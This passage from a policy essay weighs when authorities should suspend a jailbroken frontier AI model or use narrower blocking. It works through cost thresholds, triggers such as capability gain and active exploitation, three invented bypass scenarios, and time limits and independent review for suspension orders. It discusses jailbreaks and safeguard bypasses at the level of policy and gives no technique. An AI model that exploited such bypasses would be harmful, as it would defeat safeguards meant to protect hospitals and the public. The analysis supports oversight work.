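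Suspension and wider blocking both prevent less harm if attackers can switch to another model. If half the harm would happen anyway, the two thresholds double to $900 million and $180 million. If 80% would happen anyway, they rise to $2.25 billion and $450 million. According to The Record, the security professionals who opposed the June order argued that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. If so, both thresholds rise quickly in the months after a model's release.

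The best choice can also change as a repair progresses. Suppose the expected harm is $200 million a day, a crude block that prevents half of it is ready now, and a retrained classifier that prevents 90% will take five days. The authority should suspend the model for five days and then restore it with the new classifier. Over 30 days, this would cost $875 million, compared with $1.5 billion for keeping the model offline and $1.15 billion for using the crude block until the classifier is ready.

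The same reasoning applies when nobody yet knows how bad a bypass is. If a bypass has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm a day and is otherwise harmless, the expected harm is $100 million a day. That is just enough to justify suspension if the only alternative removes half the risk. But if a laboratory can find out in a day whether the bypass is harmful, the suspension should need to last only that day in 99 cases out of 100.

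### Where irreversible harm strains the rule

The expected-cost calculation treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a certain small loss. Suppose wider blocking leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a mass-casualty attack, whose harm officials value at $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $10 million a day. Blocking's other costs bring its total to $15 million a day, compared with $50 million for suspension. Over a year, however, the chance of an attack reaches about 1 in 270. Many people would reject that risk despite the lower expected cost, because no later saving could reverse the deaths.

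An authority could first set a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, then choose the least disruptive measure that keeps the probability below it. If the ceiling were 1 in 1,000 a year, wider blocking would not be enough, and officials would have to consider disabling the function or limiting it to verified users before considering a suspension.

A suspension can also do lasting damage. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* quotes a complaint in which Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion had a strong incentive to describe its losses that way because it was asking for a court order. Still, a small company can close before access returns, and a hospital whose staff lose their best tool may be hacked in the meantime. Decisions about suspension should account for these losses, although a start-up's bankruptcy is far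 less serious than a pandemic.

### Triggers for a stronger measure

Officials will rarely have a reliable figure for expected harm. Instead, they can look for facts that would change the calculation and publish in advance how they will treat those facts.

The first consideration is how much capability the jailbroken model adds to what attackers already have, because that limits how much harm any measure can prevent. If it adds none, a notice and a deadline are enough. The jailbreak's breadth affects how well a partial measure works. A developer can block the single task that a narrow jailbreak unlocks, but someone with a universal jailbreak can switch to another task, so blocking one removes little of the risk.

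Active exploitation makes harm more likely and leaves less time to prepare a careful repair. A long repair time favours a temporary restriction, and harm that can't be undone favours acting before the developer finishes investigating. The quality of the evidence should mostly affect how long a restriction lasts. A credible but untested report might justify suspension for a day or two, but an independent laboratory should have to reproduce the result before a longer one.

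Under these triggers, a suspension beyond the first few days would need all of the following:

- a large capability gain that a laboratory has confirmed
- a technique that works across a class of dangerous tasks, or evidence that attackers are already using it
- no narrower measure that the developer could put in place soon enough

The severity scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum could be used to judge gain and breadth, but the other facts have to come from elsewhere.

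Three invented findings show how the triggers would work:

| | Minor bypass | Narrow bypass with one grave result | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | A flaw that common scanners also find | A working attack on an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use | Most blocked cyber tasks |
| Capability gain | None | Large, for one target | Large |
| Active exploitation | None found | None found | Several accounts, after someone posted it online |
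| Time to repair | Weeks | Hours to block work on that software | Weeks |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse | Patients could die | Some attacks could kill |
| Evidence | A laboratory confirms that weaker tools do the same | A laboratory has reproduced the attack | A laboratory has reproduced it on several tasks |
| Expected harm per day | Close to zero | $60 million | $600 million |
| Response | Notice and a deadline | Block work on that software at once | Suspend, then return to verified users first |

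For the minor bypass, even wider blocking would do more harm than it prevented. The developer might reasonably allow what the bypass unlocked, as Anthropic later did with searching source code for flaws.

In the hospital case, suppose that blocking all work on the affected software costs $2 million a day and removes 95% of the risk. Including the expected harm from the remaining risk, the total is $5 million a day, a tenth of the cost of suspension. The developer should also search its records for anyone who has already obtained the attack and warn the software's maker. The most important repair is the maker's update rather than a change to the AI model, because the attack no longer works on hospitals that have installed the update. If the grave result were instructions for a pathogen, there would be no such update. It would then be easier to justify disabling the model's help with that part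 of biology for everyone except verified researchers, and keeping it disabled for longer.

For the universal jailbreak, a partial measure that removes half the risk leaves a total cost of $305 million a day, compared with $50 million for suspension. This assumes that the jailbreak is public and that attackers have no equally capable model to use instead. If a trusted tester had reported it in confidence and the expected harm were $20 million a day, the partial measure would cost $15 million in total, so the developer could stay online while it worked to a short deadline. If an equally capable open model were available and 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the partial measure would again be better, at $575 million compared with $590 million, though neither option would help much.

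The Amazon finding counts as a minor bypass if Anthropic's tests on weaker models were right. Officials who doubted those tests had grounds for a brief suspension while someone repeated them. Keeping Fable 5 under the order for 18 days would have required evidence that the government has not published.

### Conditions on the power to suspend

Even good triggers do little if an official can ignore them. Anthropic complained that the government gave it only verbal evidence before the June order. The rules could instead require an authority to show the developer the prompts and outputs on the day it acts, and to publish a summary once the developer has fixed the weakness. Just Security wanted Commerce to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Publishing that likelihood would also make it harder to single out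 one company.

Someone other than the official who orders a measure should check the evidence for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order because the head of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money. These assessors would evaluate models before release, but the centres could also reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on competing models.

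Every suspension should also have an end date. An emergency order could lapse after three days unless a laboratory confirms the finding, and after two weeks unless an independent panel renews it. These periods are suggestions, and a biological finding might need more time. Without a limit, the developer has to negotiate to restore its model, and officials can ask for concessions unrelated to the flaw.

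Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to provide the review. The government lifted the June order a week after Legion sued. European product law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, the AI Act applies these rules to general-purpose models. A US law could copy them.

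Finally, the order should state what will end it. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy Lutnick. The order could name a set of tests and a pass mark, such as blocking the reported technique and most variants an outside team devises within a week.

Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want rules of this kind in legislation, and Anthropic wants them to apply equally to every frontier developer. Anthropic would benefit from this protection, having just lost access to its own market without it, and so would a competitor facing the next order.

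### Where the four positions would object

Supporters of a strict halting rule would reject the cost comparison for the most dangerous capabilities, because officials would have to estimate the harm before acting. They would object most to the end date, because the model would return to service after three days even if the laboratory had not finished and the safeguards were still in doubt.

People who want to tolerate narrow failures would accept most of the measures and triggers, but they would worry about suspending a model on an untested report, even for a day, because competitors and hostile officials could produce such reports whenever they liked. They would also give more weight to the harm of disabling security functions, since defenders would lose those functions immediately and the measure might not prevent any attacks.

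Those who want public authorities to set the acceptable risk in advance would point out that the calculation protects successful products. If a model became so widely used that suspending it cost $500 million a day instead of $50 million, the expected harm needed to justify suspension over a partial measure that prevents 90% of the harm would rise from $450 million a day to almost $5 billion. The public would have to accept more risk because more businesses depended on the model. A fixed ceiling on risk prevents this, and supporters of this approach would set one for every serious harm, including reversible ones.

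Some people who would rely less on safeguards favour verified access, which they would require for the most dangerous capabilities from the start rather than introduce after a bypass. Others put their hopes in stronger defences. They would accept a short suspension if defenders used the time to repair their systems, but would see little reason to impose one just to wait for a better classifier.
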